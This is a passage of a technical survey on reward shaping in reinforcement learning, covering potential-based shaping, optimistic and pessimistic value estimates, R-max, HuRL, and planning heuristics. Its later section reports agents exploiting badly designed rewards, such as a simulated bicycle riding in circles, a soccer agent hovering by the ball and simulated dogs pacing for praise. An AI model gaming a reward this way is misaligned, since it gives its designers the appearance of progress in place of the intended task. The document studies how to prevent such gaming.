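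The cap allows the learner to skip parts of the task. Suppose a state is truly worth 0.9, and one of its actions earns nothing immediately and leads to a state with an estimate of 0.5. If β is 1.5, that action can be worth at most 0.75, so the learner drops it after a limited number of tries. It also stops visiting any state it could reach only through such actions. If β is 1.9, the limit is 0.95, and the learner can't rule the action out this way.

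For T episodes of H steps with A actions, the main term of the regret bound is proportional, up to a logarithm, to

H · βṼ_max · √(N·A·T),

where Ṽ_max is the largest estimate and N counts only the states that the estimate fails to rule out. The usual bound has H² in front and counts every state.

Gupta and colleagues tested this in small mazes, using the true values multiplied by random errors as the estimate. The full method had lower regret than plain UCBVI in all three mazes, and the cap contributed more than the scaled bonuses. The gain was largest in a corridor where the learner starts in the middle and one half leads nowhere, because the learner can use the estimate to rule out that half. The gain was much smaller in a corridor with only one direction to explore. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.5 made little difference, but very large values of β slowed learning.

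Gupta and colleagues get this speed by giving up the protection that potential-based shaping offers against bad estimates. A potential works like a starting value, which experience can correct, but a cap stays in place. If βṼ is below the true value of a state on the best route, the learner may reject that route for good. They reduce this risk by having the program choose β during training. When the errors were moderate, this worked about as well as knowing β in advance.

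### Scale and offset

Even a perfect potential can fail to help if it doesn't suit the learner's starting values. Müller and Kudenko demonstrate this on a 25-by-25 grid with a reward of 1 in the far corner and Φ = V*. Every optimal move then has a shaped reward of 0, and every other move has a negative shaped reward. Learners whose estimates started at 1 or −1 failed to find a good route within 100,000 steps. A learner whose estimates started at 0 found one quickly, although its performance took much longer to settle.

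If all the estimates start at Q₀, the first update raises an estimate only when the shaped reward is more than (1 − γ)Q₀. With Q₀ = −1 and γ = 0.95, this threshold is −0.05. Twenty steps from the goal, a move in the wrong direction has a shaped reward of about −0.037, so its estimate goes up. A greedy learner that tries this move first will then repeat it. With Q₀ = 1, the threshold is +0.05, and the first update lowers even the best move's estimate.

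Müller and Kudenko correct the mismatch by adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. If r is the usual reward for a step, the constant is

r/(1 − γ) − Q₀.

For the learner that starts at −1 on the grid, r is 0 and the constant is +1, which cancels the −1. The grid experiments used three starting values and gave a reward only at the goal. In each case, only the matching constant led to the best route within 250,000 steps.

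The correction is less reliable when every step gives a reward of −1. With γ = 0.95 and Q₀ = 0, the constant is −20, which is the return for never finishing. Terminal potentials must stay at 0, so any ending, including a timeout, now brings an extra reward of 20. Some runs found the goal very quickly, while others got stuck returning to a square where an earlier episode had timed out.

Rescaling the potential can't replace the offset, because the last step subtracts Φ(s) from the reward. If the square next to the goal has a potential of 5 and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, the last step has a shaped reward of −4. A learner whose value estimates start at 0 will therefore initially rate finishing as bad. Müller and Kudenko show that when the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the potentials must all fit within a range of 1 to avoid such false signals.

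Discounting creates a similar problem for small improvements. With γ = 0.99, a step that raises the potential from 0.900 to 0.905 earns 0.99 × 0.905 − 0.900, or about −0.004. The proposed remedy is to make the potential grow exponentially, for example by using 32^Φ in place of Φ. Any improvement of more than about 0.003 in Φ then earns a positive reward, whatever the starting level.

The offset also affected learning in neural networks, although the exact equivalence with starting values no longer applies. In the pole-balancing task, where each step earns a reward of 1, networks with a zero or upward offset learned faster than networks without shaping, while those with a downward offset hardly learned. In a task where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, with a penalty of 1 per step, the most reliable offset was the one that cancelled the penalty.

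### Planning heuristics as potentials

*Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* tests larger problems, using two heuristics from automated planning as potentials. Both are computed on a simplified problem in which no action undoes anything. The additive heuristic estimates the number of actions needed for each subgoal separately and sums the estimates, so it counts an action twice if the action serves two subgoals. The FF heuristic counts the actions in one plan for the simplified problem, which may not be the shortest plan. Both can overestimate, so neither is admissible.

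In each of eight planning domains, a network trained on small problems learned a residual to add to the heuristic. The sum then guided a greedy search on much larger problems, with a limit of 100,000 evaluated states. In the block-stacking domain, for example, training problems had 2 to 6 blocks and test problems had 10 to 50. The table gives averages over 20 training runs for five domains with the additive heuristic.

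| Domain (test problems) | Goals reached in training, unshaped | Goals reached in training, shaped | Solved by the heuristic alone | Solved after unshaped training | Solved after shaped training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks (250) | 362 | 527 | 126 | 73 | 187 |
| Ferry (250) | 516 | 976 | 138 | 40 | 234 |
| Logistics (250) | 93 | 502 | 106 | 0 | 54 |
| Parking (700) | 400 | 809 | 607 | 1 | 619 |
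| Visitall (252) | 211 | 198 | 252 | 208 | 252 |

Shaping usually helped the learner reach the goal more often during training, as its equivalence to a better starting guess would suggest. The exception was Visitall, where the task is to visit squares of a grid, though the FF heuristic helped there too (350 goals).

The test results are less clear evidence for shaping, because the heuristic also contributes directly to the final search. In logistics, that search did worse after training than with the heuristic alone. The drop was even larger with the FF heuristic, from 243 solved problems to 80, and in a satellite-scheduling domain the number fell from 222 to 163. Part of the reason may be that the networks in these two domains had four layers instead of six, to save memory. Policy invariance doesn't prevent such drops, because it concerns the optimal policy and not how well a network handles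 unfamiliar problems.

In *Exploiting Symbolic Heuristics for the Synthesis of Domain-Specific Temporal Planning Guidance*, Brugnara, Valentini and Micheli (2025) apply the same idea to temporal planning, where actions take time and can overlap. Their step reward is −1 and their episodes have a maximum length, so they can set γ to 1 and use Φ = −h without the correction for discounting. They tested three domains: scheduling jobs for machines served by moving agents (655 problems), collecting parts in a warehouse (725), and mending fuses by the light of a match (575). They trained each network on four-fifths of the problems in a domain and tested it on the rest.

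Networks that learned a residual on the FF heuristic solved more problems than networks that learned from scratch, and needed far fewer training episodes to perform well. Brugnara and colleagues also compared their full method, which also changes the reward and the search, with an earlier method that learns from scratch. The full method solved more problems in the scheduling and fuse domains after 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 episodes, and about as many in the warehouse domain. The FF heuristic is very weak on its own in the warehouse domain, but the network still learned much faster there with the heuristic than from scratch.

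## Whether the estimate should be optimistic or pessimistic

An estimate that guides exploration can mislead a learner by being too high or too low, and published advice conflicts on which error to avoid. *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov, 2008) requires a potential that never falls below the optimal value (Φ ≥ V*), which is the admissibility condition of A* in reward terms. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) recommends estimates that never exceed V*. Grześ argues that the requirement Φ ≥ V* came from an algebra mistake. Most of the disagreement arises because the learners use the estimate differently.

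### Why R-max needs optimism

Asmuth and colleagues worked with R-max, an algorithm that Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002. R-max builds a model of its task by recording the next state and reward each time it takes an action in a state. Until it has tried an action m times in a state, it treats that state-action pair as unknown and, instead of using the records, assigns the pair a value of Vmax, the largest return possible in the task. After the mth try, the pair becomes known and R-max uses the records instead. It then computes the best policy for the updated model and follows it until another pair becomes known.

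R-max explores without a separate bonus because it assumes that unknown state-action pairs return Vmax. If the best plan in the model leads to an unknown pair, the learner goes there and collects data. Otherwise, a detour to the unknown pairs would not have been worthwhile even if they did return Vmax. With a suitable m, the number of visits after which a pair counts as known, R-max very probably acts close to optimally on all but a polynomial number of steps. Algorithms with this guarantee are called PAC-MDP (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct").

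A* with h = 0, which is Dijkstra's algorithm, uses the most optimistic estimate of the remaining cost, so it searches in every direction. R-max likewise tries many actions that a better-informed learner would skip.

Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, give R-max better information in the form of an estimate U(s,a) for each pair, which it uses in place of Vmax while the pair is unknown. They require U(s,a) ≥ Q*(s,a) everywhere. Ignoring logarithms, their bound on the number of poor steps is proportional to

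Vmax³ · S · N / (ε³(1 − γ)³),

where S is the number of states, a poor step is one at which the learner's policy falls short of the optimal value by more than a small constant times ε, and N counts the pairs with U(s,a) ≥ V*(s) − ε. The other pairs drop out because some action in the state always looks worth at least about V*(s), so the learner has no reason to choose one whose optimistic estimate is lower. N can't be smaller than S, since the best action in each state always counts. With four actions per state, even perfect estimates reduce N by at most a factor of four, although good estimates may also allow a smaller Vmax.

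To see why U must not be too low, suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between door X, worth 10, and door Y, worth 5, and has already tried Y often enough to know its value. If U is 11 for X, R-max tries X, finds after m tries that it is worth 10, and keeps choosing it. If U is 4 for X, R-max always chooses Y, because 4 is less than 5, and never collects the data that would correct the estimate. A greedy Q-learner whose starting values are too low can get stuck in the same way.

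One way to get an optimistic estimate is to solve an easier version of the task. Grześ and Kudenko (2009), in *Learning Shaping Rewards in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, compute a potential from a model with no obstacles, in which every action has its intended effect. A robot that could walk through walls would reach its goal at least as soon as a real one, so the values are too high, just as straight-line distances on a road map are too short. Their algorithm refines this model as the learner gains experience. The refined potential is more informative but has a small chance of no longer being admissible.

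### Grześ's correction

Grześ starts from the total that R-max assigns to a plan. If the plan reaches its first unknown state at step N, this total is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(N−1) r_{N−1} + γ^N Vmax.

With potential-based shaping, the usual cancellation gives

shaped total = unshaped total + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The plan stops at the unknown state, so the potential there stays in the plan's total, as it does at a terminal state. If Φ is zero at every unknown state and at the task's terminal states, shaping lowers every plan's total by the same Φ(s₀), and R-max explores exactly as it would without shaping. Even a perfect potential on the known states would make no difference, because R-max already computes the best policy for the known part of its model.

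So the potential has to differ between unknown states to affect exploration. Grześ proves that R-max stays optimistic if Φ is non-negative at unknown states and zero at known terminal states, whatever its values elsewhere. A non-negative Φ(s_N) never lowers a plan's total compared with a potential of zero at the unknown states. The theorem doesn't require Φ ≥ V*, so a designer only needs to rank the unknown states and give the more promising ones higher potentials.

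This result is compatible with the requirement that U(s,a) ≥ Q*(s,a) because the two conditions apply to different algorithms. In Grześ's version, an unknown state is worth Vmax + Φ(s_N), and Vmax is already optimistic without Φ. In the version that Strehl and colleagues analyse, the estimate replaces Vmax, so the estimate itself has to be high enough.

An estimate can save more exploration when it replaces Vmax than when it is added to Vmax. Suppose Vmax is 100 and the learner knows an option worth 50. An unknown state nearby is truly worth 20, and its estimate is 30. If the learner replaces Vmax with the estimate, it compares 30 with 50 and rightly skips the state. If it adds the estimate to Vmax, it values the state at 130 and explores it. A non-negative potential can't lower an unknown state's value below what plain R-max assigns.

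A high potential can also cause extra exploration. With γ = 0.9, an unknown state ten steps away adds about 35 to a plan under plain R-max, so the learner stays with a known plan worth 50. A potential of 100 at the unknown state raises the 35 to 70, and the learner explores it instead.

To get the saving within Grześ's equation, the potential would have to be negative. In the first example, Φ = −70 gives the unknown state an estimated value of 30, which is still above its true value of 20. Non-negative potentials are therefore sufficient for optimism but not necessary, since the looser condition Vmax + Φ ≥ V* at unknown states would also preserve it.

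Asmuth and colleagues probably analysed a different algorithm from the one Grześ analysed, and each paper's condition is sound for its own algorithm. Grześ writes that Asmuth and colleagues needed admissibility because they mistakenly added γ^N Vmax to the shaped total. But an extra Vmax would make unknown states look even better, so it would not create a need for higher potentials. A missing Vmax would, because the unknown state would then be worth only Φ(s_N). Strehl and colleagues, who include Littman, a co-author of the 2008 paper by Asmuth and colleagues, cite that paper for the method of incorporating admissible heuristics into R-max. In their own algorithm, the estimate replaces Vmax. The abstract of the 2008 paper also describes potential-based shaping as "redefined" for learners that build a model.

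In 2009, Grześ and Kudenko added ordinary shaping rewards to the planning step of R-max and required the potential to be admissible. The 2017 equation shows that this requirement was stricter than necessary if unknown states keep their value of Vmax.

### Letting the estimate stand in for the future

Cheng and colleagues begin by noting that potential-based shaping does not shorten the learner's horizon. If Φ = V*, a learner could find the best action by looking only at the next shaped reward, but an ordinary learner still maximises the return over many steps. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps, and learning which early action led to which late reward takes a lot of data.

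Their method, heuristic-guided reinforcement learning (HuRL), shortens this horizon. It trains the learner with a changed reward and a smaller discount factor:

r̃ = r + (1 − λ)γE[Φ(s')] and γ̃ = λγ,

where λ is between 0 and 1. (They call the estimate h, but it estimates value, so it is Φ in the notation used here.) With λ = 1, this is the original task. With λ = 0, the learner looks only one step ahead and picks the action with the highest r + γE[Φ(s')]. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the horizon falls from 100 steps to about 17. HuRL can start with a small λ and raise it towards 1 during training, so that the learner relies on the estimate early and on its own experience later.

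The added reward depends on the level of Φ, which would normally encourage a learner to linger in high-scoring states. In HuRL, the smaller discount factor removes part of the future from the learner's calculation, and the added reward puts back an estimate of the missing part. If Φ = V*, the two changes balance exactly:

r + (1 − λ)γV*(s') + λγV*(s') = r + γV*(s').

If Φ is too high, it can make the learner prefer a dead end to a real reward. Suppose a dead end has no rewards and no exit, but Φ is 10 there. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the learner receives 0.05 × 0.99 × 10 = 0.495 for every step it spends there. Discounted by λγ per step, this totals about 8.3, so the learner will prefer the dead end to a real reward of 8. Potential-based shaping with the full discount factor γ would not create this preference.

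HuRL is closely related to the mistake, described earlier, of using one discount factor in the shaping code and another in the learner. A learner that receives the shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) but discounts by λγ has the same optimal policies as a HuRL learner. Cheng and colleagues introduce the mismatch deliberately and calculate how much it reduces performance.

They prove that the shortfall of any policy π in the original task splits into two parts:

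V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = regret + bias,

regret = λ[Ṽ*(s₀) − Ṽ^π(s₀)] + (1 − λ)/(1 − γ) · avg[Ṽ*(s) − Ṽ^π(s)],

bias = [V*(s₀) − Ṽ*(s₀)] + γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γ) · avg[Φ(s') − Ṽ*(s')].

Values with a tilde belong to the shortened task. "Avg" is an average over the states π visits in the original task, with earlier visits weighted more heavily. Regret is the loss from solving the shortened task imperfectly, and bias is the loss from the shortened task differing from the original. A smaller λ makes the regret easier to reduce with limited data, but it can increase the bias.

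If Φ is within ε of V* at every state, Cheng and colleagues show that

bias ≤ (1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)² · ε.

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the limit is about 35ε, and with λ = 0 it is 10,000ε. This is much looser than it needs to be. It even allows a bias of ε when λ = 1, although the bias there is zero. An earlier line of their own proof simplifies to

bias ≤ 2(1 − λ)γε/(1 − γ),

which gives 9.9ε and 198ε in the same two cases and falls to zero at λ = 1. An estimate that is accurate to within 0.1 everywhere would then cost at most about 1 in return at λ = 0.95, in a task where returns can reach 100.

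### Improvable estimates

These limits treat overestimates and underestimates alike. A more detailed bound separates them:

bias ≤ (1 − λ)γ · [Σ (λγ)^(t−1) (V*(s_t) − Φ(s_t)) + Σ γ^(t−1) (Φ(s_t) − Ṽ*(s_t))].

The first sum measures how far Φ underestimates the states on the optimal policy's route, and the second measures how far Φ overestimates the states the learner's policy visits. The first uses the small discount factor, so in the running example it covers about 17 steps, while the second covers about 100. Overestimating a state also attracts the learner to it, as happened with the dead end. Since the learner's policy changes during training, a designer can't know in advance which states the second sum will include.

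Cheng and colleagues therefore look for estimates that make the second sum zero or negative. They call an estimate improvable if, in every state,

max over a of r + γE[Φ(s')] ≥ Φ(s).

In other words, for some action, the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state is at least as high as the current estimate. The dead end fails this test because staying there gives 0 + 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, which is less than 10. The true value of any policy passes because the policy's own actions give equality on average. An estimate of 0 everywhere passes if no reward is negative.

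The proof uses the same balance as before. If the learner takes an action that matches the estimate, its reward in the shortened task plus the discounted estimate of the next state is r + (1 − λ)γΦ(s') + λγΦ(s') = r + γΦ(s'), which on average is at least Φ(s). Repeating the argument from each next state gives Ṽ* ≥ Φ for every λ. At λ = 1 this becomes V* ≥ Φ, so an improvable estimate is always pessimistic.

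Improvability is the consistency condition from search with the inequality reversed.

| | Consistent | Improvable |
|---|---|---|
| Condition in every state | Φ(s) ≥ max over a of r + γE[Φ(s')] | Φ(s) ≤ max over a of r + γE[Φ(s')] |
| What it implies | Φ ≥ V* (admissible) | Φ ≤ V* (pessimistic) |
| Expected shaped rewards | no action has a positive one | at least one action has a non-negative one |

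Only V* satisfies both conditions, at least when γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. A pessimistic estimate can fail to be improvable, just as an admissible one can be inconsistent. For example, if γ = 1 and the only move from state P leads with no reward to state Q, from which the last step earns 5, then both states are worth 5. If Φ(P) = 5 and Φ(Q) = 1, neither estimate is too high, but the move from P gives 0 + 1 = 1, which is less than Φ(P).

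Pessimism alone doesn't make an estimate useful, however. Cheng and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to every value of Φ leaves both the bias and the regret unchanged. When γ is below 1, subtracting a large enough constant makes any bounded estimate improvable, because the left side of the condition falls by the full constant and the right side by only γ times that constant. The second sum in the bound then shrinks, but the first grows, and the policy is no better. An improvable estimate must also be close to V* along the optimal route to keep the bias small.

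The same point holds in an example with ten states in a row. The learner starts at state 3, the two end states are absorbing, and γ is 0.9. Moving left from state 2 gives a reward of 0.1 and moving right from state 4 gives −0.2, but rewards further along make right the better direction. With λ = 0.5 and an estimate of 0 everywhere, the learner responds only to the nearby rewards and goes left.

Cheng and colleagues then try two other estimates with λ = 0.5. The first is the value function of the short-sighted policy that resulted from the zero estimate. With it, the learner still fails to find the optimal policy, and succeeds only as λ approaches 1. The second is the value function of a policy that moves at random. This policy earns less from the starting state than the short-sighted one, but its values rise and fall along the row in the same way as V*, and with them the learner achieves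 the optimal return. Both estimates are improvable because both are value functions of policies.

Pessimism is useful in practice when the estimate is learned from old data. A neural network fitted to recorded returns may give high values to states unlike any in the records, and those errors increase the second sum if the learner visits those states. Some algorithms for learning from fixed data keep their values low where data are sparse. Cheng and colleagues show that such an algorithm produces an improvable estimate if its value for each state-action pair never exceeds r + γE[Φ(s')]. The data then need to cover only the states that the optimal policy visits.

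### Experiments with a shortened horizon

Cheng and colleagues tested HuRL on five simulated robot tasks, with 30 random seeds per method. The learner was soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control. In the first task, a robot arm had to reach a target and received a reward of −1 per step until it did. The estimate was the current reward minus 100 times the distance to the target. SAC struggled to learn this task with either the original reward or potential-based shaping, while HuRL reached optimal performance much faster.

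The other four tasks gave frequent rewards for movement. For these, the estimate came from about 500,000 steps recorded from 50 policies of mixed quality, which were saved during SAC training. A network learned to predict the returns in these records, and all the learners started from a policy that imitated the recorded behavior. HuRL learned faster overall, though the gain was small for the HalfCheetah robot, and for the Swimmer robot it may have settled on a worse policy than the other methods did. Shortening the horizon with an estimate of 0 gave no improvement over SAC starting from the same imitation policy, so the learned estimate was useful.

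SAC with potential-based shaping did worse than SAC with the original reward. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because shaping changes the scale of rewards and values, to which SAC is very sensitive. In the reaching task, the estimate for an arm 0.2 units from the target is −21, although no policy can have a return below −10 with the γ of 0.9 used there. Cheng and colleagues also point out that HuRL lets the learner use a shorter planning horizon, which shaping does not.

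This is fair evidence that shaping can fail in practice, but the experimental setup gave HuRL an advantage. The researchers tuned SAC's learning rates and discount factor without shaping, then tuned λ separately for HuRL. They report no such tuning for the shaping potential's scale or offset, although Müller and Kudenko found that the offset alone can determine whether shaping helps.

With the best settings, λ stayed at 0.5 throughout the reaching task and at 0.95 and 0.99 for two of the other robots. HuRL never returned to the original task in those runs, so the good results depended on low bias, not on the bias disappearing as λ approaches 1. For Hopper, one of these two robots, performance dropped when λ was above 0.98.

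A further test used a different learning algorithm on 16 video games, with the same settings for every game and 20 runs per game. HuRL improved learning in half of the games and roughly matched the ordinary learner in most of the others.

None of these results shows that pessimism was what helped. The main experiments used plain predictions of recorded returns and did not try to make them pessimistic. In a separate test, Cheng and colleagues detected states unlike those in the data and gave them the lowest return on record. This version helped slightly with one robot, did worse than the plain predictions with two, and did not improve results overall. It did not meet the conditions of their theorem either, so the theory remains largely untested.

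### Each condition protects a different kind of learner

The actual values of the two doors are 10 for X and 5 for Y, and this example shows why some learners need an optimistic estimate while others do better with a pessimistic one. The table compares R-max, which uses the estimate in place of Vmax and already knows Y, with HuRL at λ = 0. The last column is for a learner that receives potential-based shaping at the full discount factor and finds the policy with the highest return.

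| Estimates | R-max | HuRL with λ = 0 | Shaping, fully optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 11, Y = 12 (optimistic) | tries X and keeps it | chooses Y | chooses X |
| X = 4, Y = 3 (pessimistic) | never tries X | chooses X | chooses X |

R-max compares an estimate for X with the measured value of Y. It tests and corrects a high estimate for X, but does not test a low one. HuRL with λ = 0 compares two estimates and never replaces either with data, so it repeats the error in the first row every time. In the second row, both estimates are too low but in the right order. Pessimistic estimates in the wrong order, such as 2 for X and 3 for Y, would also lead HuRL to the wrong choice.

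A learner that fully optimises the return doesn't need the estimate to be optimistic or improvable, because shaping lowers the return for both doors by the same amount. R-max relies on the same property when it plans over its known states, so those states' potentials don't matter. Optimism matters when the learner is deciding what to try next, and improvability matters when it permanently uses the estimate in place of later rewards.

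More recent methods choose the direction of the error to suit the learner. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim compute upper bounds on the optimal values from past data, allowing for hidden factors that may have influenced both the recorded actions and rewards. They use these bounds as potentials for a learner that explores optimistically, and prove a better regret bound for it. *Learning Upper–Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* (2025) computes both an optimistic and a pessimistic bound from the same batch of recorded trajectories, then uses them to guide a learner as it collects new data.

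## Failures of hand-built and human-given rewards

Even with a bad potential, an agent cannot gain reward by going in circles. But people who reward progress by intuition often reward a step forward and give no penalty, or too small a penalty, for the step back, so the agent can gain reward by repeating the two.

### The bicycle

The best-known case is the circling bicycle in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998). The learner had to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. It was rewarded for moving toward the goal but not penalized for moving away, so it rode in circles. According to the passage Klassen quotes, the circles in the first experiments had "a radius of 20–50 meters around the starting point".

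Retellings often omit that those were only the first experiments and that the bicycle eventually reached a target 1,000 metres away. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024) describes the system as two neural networks, one for balancing and one for steering towards the target.

Suppose the bicycle receives a reward of 1 for every metre it moves closer to the goal. If it rides in a circle of radius 30 metres, centred 1,000 metres from the goal, its distance from the goal varies between 970 and 1,030 metres.

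| Part of the ride | Reward for approaching only | Reward for the change in distance |
|---|---|---|
| From 1,030 m to 970 m away | +60 | +60 |
| From 970 m back to 1,030 m | 0 | −60 |
| One full lap | +60 | 0 |
| Straight to the goal from 1,030 m | +1,030 | +1,030 |

The last column shows potential-based shaping with γ = 1 and Φ equal to minus the distance. When only approaching the goal is rewarded, the bicycle earns 1,080 in 18 laps, more than it earns for the whole trip to the goal, and it can keep circling to earn more.

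Whether circling is the better policy also depends on the discount factor. A lap is about 188 metres long, so circling earns roughly 0.32 per metre ridden, while riding straight to the goal earns 1 per metre but stops earning on arrival. A learner that discounts later rewards heavily would therefore ride straight. Circling is better only if a reward one kilometre further on is worth more than about two-thirds of the same reward now.

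### The soccer player

The bicycle story is usually told with another, in which a soccer-playing agent was rewarded for touching the ball, since possession matters in soccer. The agent learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as possible. Ng, Harada and Russell told this story in 1999 and credited it to David Andre and Astro Teller. In their abstract, they trace well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that are not potential-based.

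The soccer story is less well supported than the bicycle story. Andre and Teller's *Evolving Team Darwin United* describes their team for the 1998 RoboCup simulator competition but does not mention the failure. They also built the team with genetic programming instead of reinforcement learning. Genetic programming repeatedly recombines and alters the programs that score best.

If each touch is rewarded with 1, a player that repeatedly touches the ball and backs off receives 1 per loop. At two steps per loop, 200 steps beside the ball bring as much reward as a goal worth 100. A potential of 1 while the player is in contact with the ball, and 0 otherwise, would add 1 for the touch and subtract 1 when contact ends, for a total of 0. The player would also lose 1 whenever it shot at goal, which might discourage a beginner but could not make hovering better than scoring.

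Andre and Teller's paper shows another way to keep small rewards from outweighing larger ones. Their score gives each kind of success its own decimal place. Getting near the ball counts for at most a thousandth of a point, kicking it for at most a hundredth, and keeping it in the opponents' half for at most a tenth. Each goal counts for a full point, up to ten, and a win is worth 20 points more than a draw. Kicking earns credit only if the ball rolls out of kicking range. Without the cap on that credit, a hundred kicks at a hundredth each would have matched a goal.

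This scoring is not policy-invariant, because it ranks two teams that never score a goal by how well they chase and kick the ball. Like the reward in *Tev*, it preserves only the larger distinctions. But Andre and Teller wanted the small scores to matter at the start, when almost no program could score a goal even on an empty field, and to stop mattering once a team could score goals against opponents.

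### People who give rewards as they watch

An engineer can inspect a reward formula for profitable loops before training starts, but there is no formula when a person watches a learner and rewards it move by move. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested whether such rewards contain profitable loops.

The task was to train a cartoon dog on a grid of nine tiles. The dog started in the bottom left corner, and the house was in the top right. A path ran up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles were a garden the dog was supposed to avoid. After each move, the trainer responded on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) through −0.5 (a scolding), 0 (nothing) and 0.5 (praise) to 1 (a few treats).

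A trainer praises every correct move and scolds every incorrect one while the dog walks a loop that cuts back through the garden. The last column of the table uses a potential of −0.5 for each step between the dog's tile and the house, with γ = 1.

| Move | Praise or scolding | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|
| Up the path | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Up the path | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Right, along the path | +0.5 | +0.5 |
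| Down, into the garden | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Down, further into the garden | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Left, out of the garden to the start | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Whole loop | +1.0 | 0 |

The two columns differ only in the last row before the total. The trainer praises the dog for leaving the garden, since it ought to leave. But leaving also takes the dog back to the start, four steps from the house, so the reward from the potential is negative.

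In the first experiment of *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), 39 people recruited online each judged 24 isolated moves that covered every possible move on the grid. Their responses to the six moves in this loop added up to +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39. Thirty-five of the 39 also thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

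Of the two main groups of trainers, one (15 people) rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. The other (16 people) rewarded any step onto a path tile, even a step away from the house. A dog that maximises reward could exploit the second pattern by pacing back and forth on the path. Eleven of those 16 trainers had mentioned the house when they described the goal beforehand, so most of them had understood the task.

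Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 new trainers to test whether mixing comments such as "good dog" with rewards such as a biscuit on one scale had confused people. Half used a scale of physical rewards and punishments (shock, tap, rub, biscuit), and the other half used a scale of scolding and praise. Profitable loops appeared in the responses of 36 out of 40 people in the first group and 35 out of 40 in the second.

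Trainers might also remove the loops over time by phasing out rewards. In Ho and colleagues' second experiment, 37 people each trained one dog over eight simulated days. The dog's moves were fixed in advance so that it appeared to improve, and on the last day it walked the loop. The average total reward for the loop had fallen to +0.67, but 24 of the 37 trainers still gave a positive total. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog performed perfectly for seven days before walking the loop, and the average was +0.19, not statistically distinguishable from zero. However, trainers were still rewarding the intermediate steps, so other loops may still have yielded a net positive reward.

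In the most telling experiment, the simulated dogs actually learned from their trainers' responses. Ho and colleagues had 180 people each train one of six learning algorithms for ten simulated days. Four of the algorithms maximised total reward. The other two treated each response as evidence about which behaviour the trainer had in mind, and used Bayesian inference to find the most probable one. All six learned to stay on the path, but only the two Bayesian learners reliably went into the house. The reward maximisers collected praise along the path instead.

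The reward maximisers could learn the task. In simulations, all six algorithms learned it from an artificial trainer that gave a high reward for entering the house and punished only steps into the garden or backwards along the path. Human trainers did not move towards this strategy when they saw their dog pacing about. They praised the reward maximisers for intermediate steps no less than they praised the other learners. The algorithms that planned ahead, which were best at exploiting the praise, received slightly more of it than those that learned by trial and error.

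### Discounting human rewards

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had already described this problem in 2012, calling it "positive circuits". They observed that people tend to give more positive than negative reward, and concluded that a learner trained by a person on a task that ends at a goal should discount later rewards heavily.

The dog's loop shows why this helps. Suppose entering the house earns a treat worth 1 and ends the day, and the other responses are as in the table. For a dog on the tile next to the house, walking the loop forever is worth about 2.6 if γ is 0.95, so the dog stays outside. If γ is 0.9, the loop is worth only about 0.9, so the dog goes in. The loop loses value because the two scoldings come before the praise, and a lower γ reduces later rewards more.

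The right discount depends on the trainer. If the trainer praises any step on the path, pacing back and forth earns 0.5 at every step, which is worth 5 when γ = 0.9. The dog prefers the house only if γ is below 0.5. A learner with γ = 0 is safe from every loop, since it looks only at the response to its next move. But it can't plan, so the trainer has to show it the right move in every situation, and a single treat at the door teaches it nothing about how to get there.

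Heavy discounting works here because it brings the learner closer to what the trainers apparently expected. Ho and colleagues explain the loops by proposing that people use reward to communicate. On this account, praise means "that was the right move", and repeating it ten times does not make the move ten times as right. A learner that adds up this praise as reward can come to value walking in circles more than finishing.

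People also seem to expect others to read punishment this way. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect harmless but communicative punishments to work as well as harmful ones.

The explanation does not predict that some trainers would praise any step on the path, or that praise would gradually decline once the dog had learned. The trainers may have been teaching "stay on the path" first and leaving the house for later, or they may have expected the dog to recognise path tiles as a type. The grid was also tiny. But the practical problem is the same whichever account of the trainers' thinking is right, because both main patterns of feedback created loops with net positive reward.

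Anyone who collects judgements of progress should therefore settle what they mean before turning them into rewards. If people are asked "was that a good move?", their answers are advice about actions. A learner can infer the intended behaviour from this advice or, as PIES does, let it guide its choices and then fade it out. Neither use requires adding the advice to the reward. If people's judgements must enter the reward, it is safer to ask "how close is this to being finished?" about each state and let the software compute the differences between states.

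Ho and colleagues did not test the second question, and people might answer it badly. Some might rate every path tile highly because the dog is allowed to be there. Used as a potential, those ratings would give the dog little guidance about which way to walk, but it would gain no reward by pacing along the path. When the same ratings were given as rewards at each step, they kept the dogs from entering the house.

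### Reward code written by language models

Engineers increasingly use language models to write rewards. Text2Reward (2024) generates reward code from a task description and a compact description of the environment. Eureka (2024) generates hundreds of candidate programs, tests them by training agents in parallel simulations, and improves them by evolutionary search. Neither system requires the generated reward to be a difference in potential, so protection against bad rewards has to come from testing.

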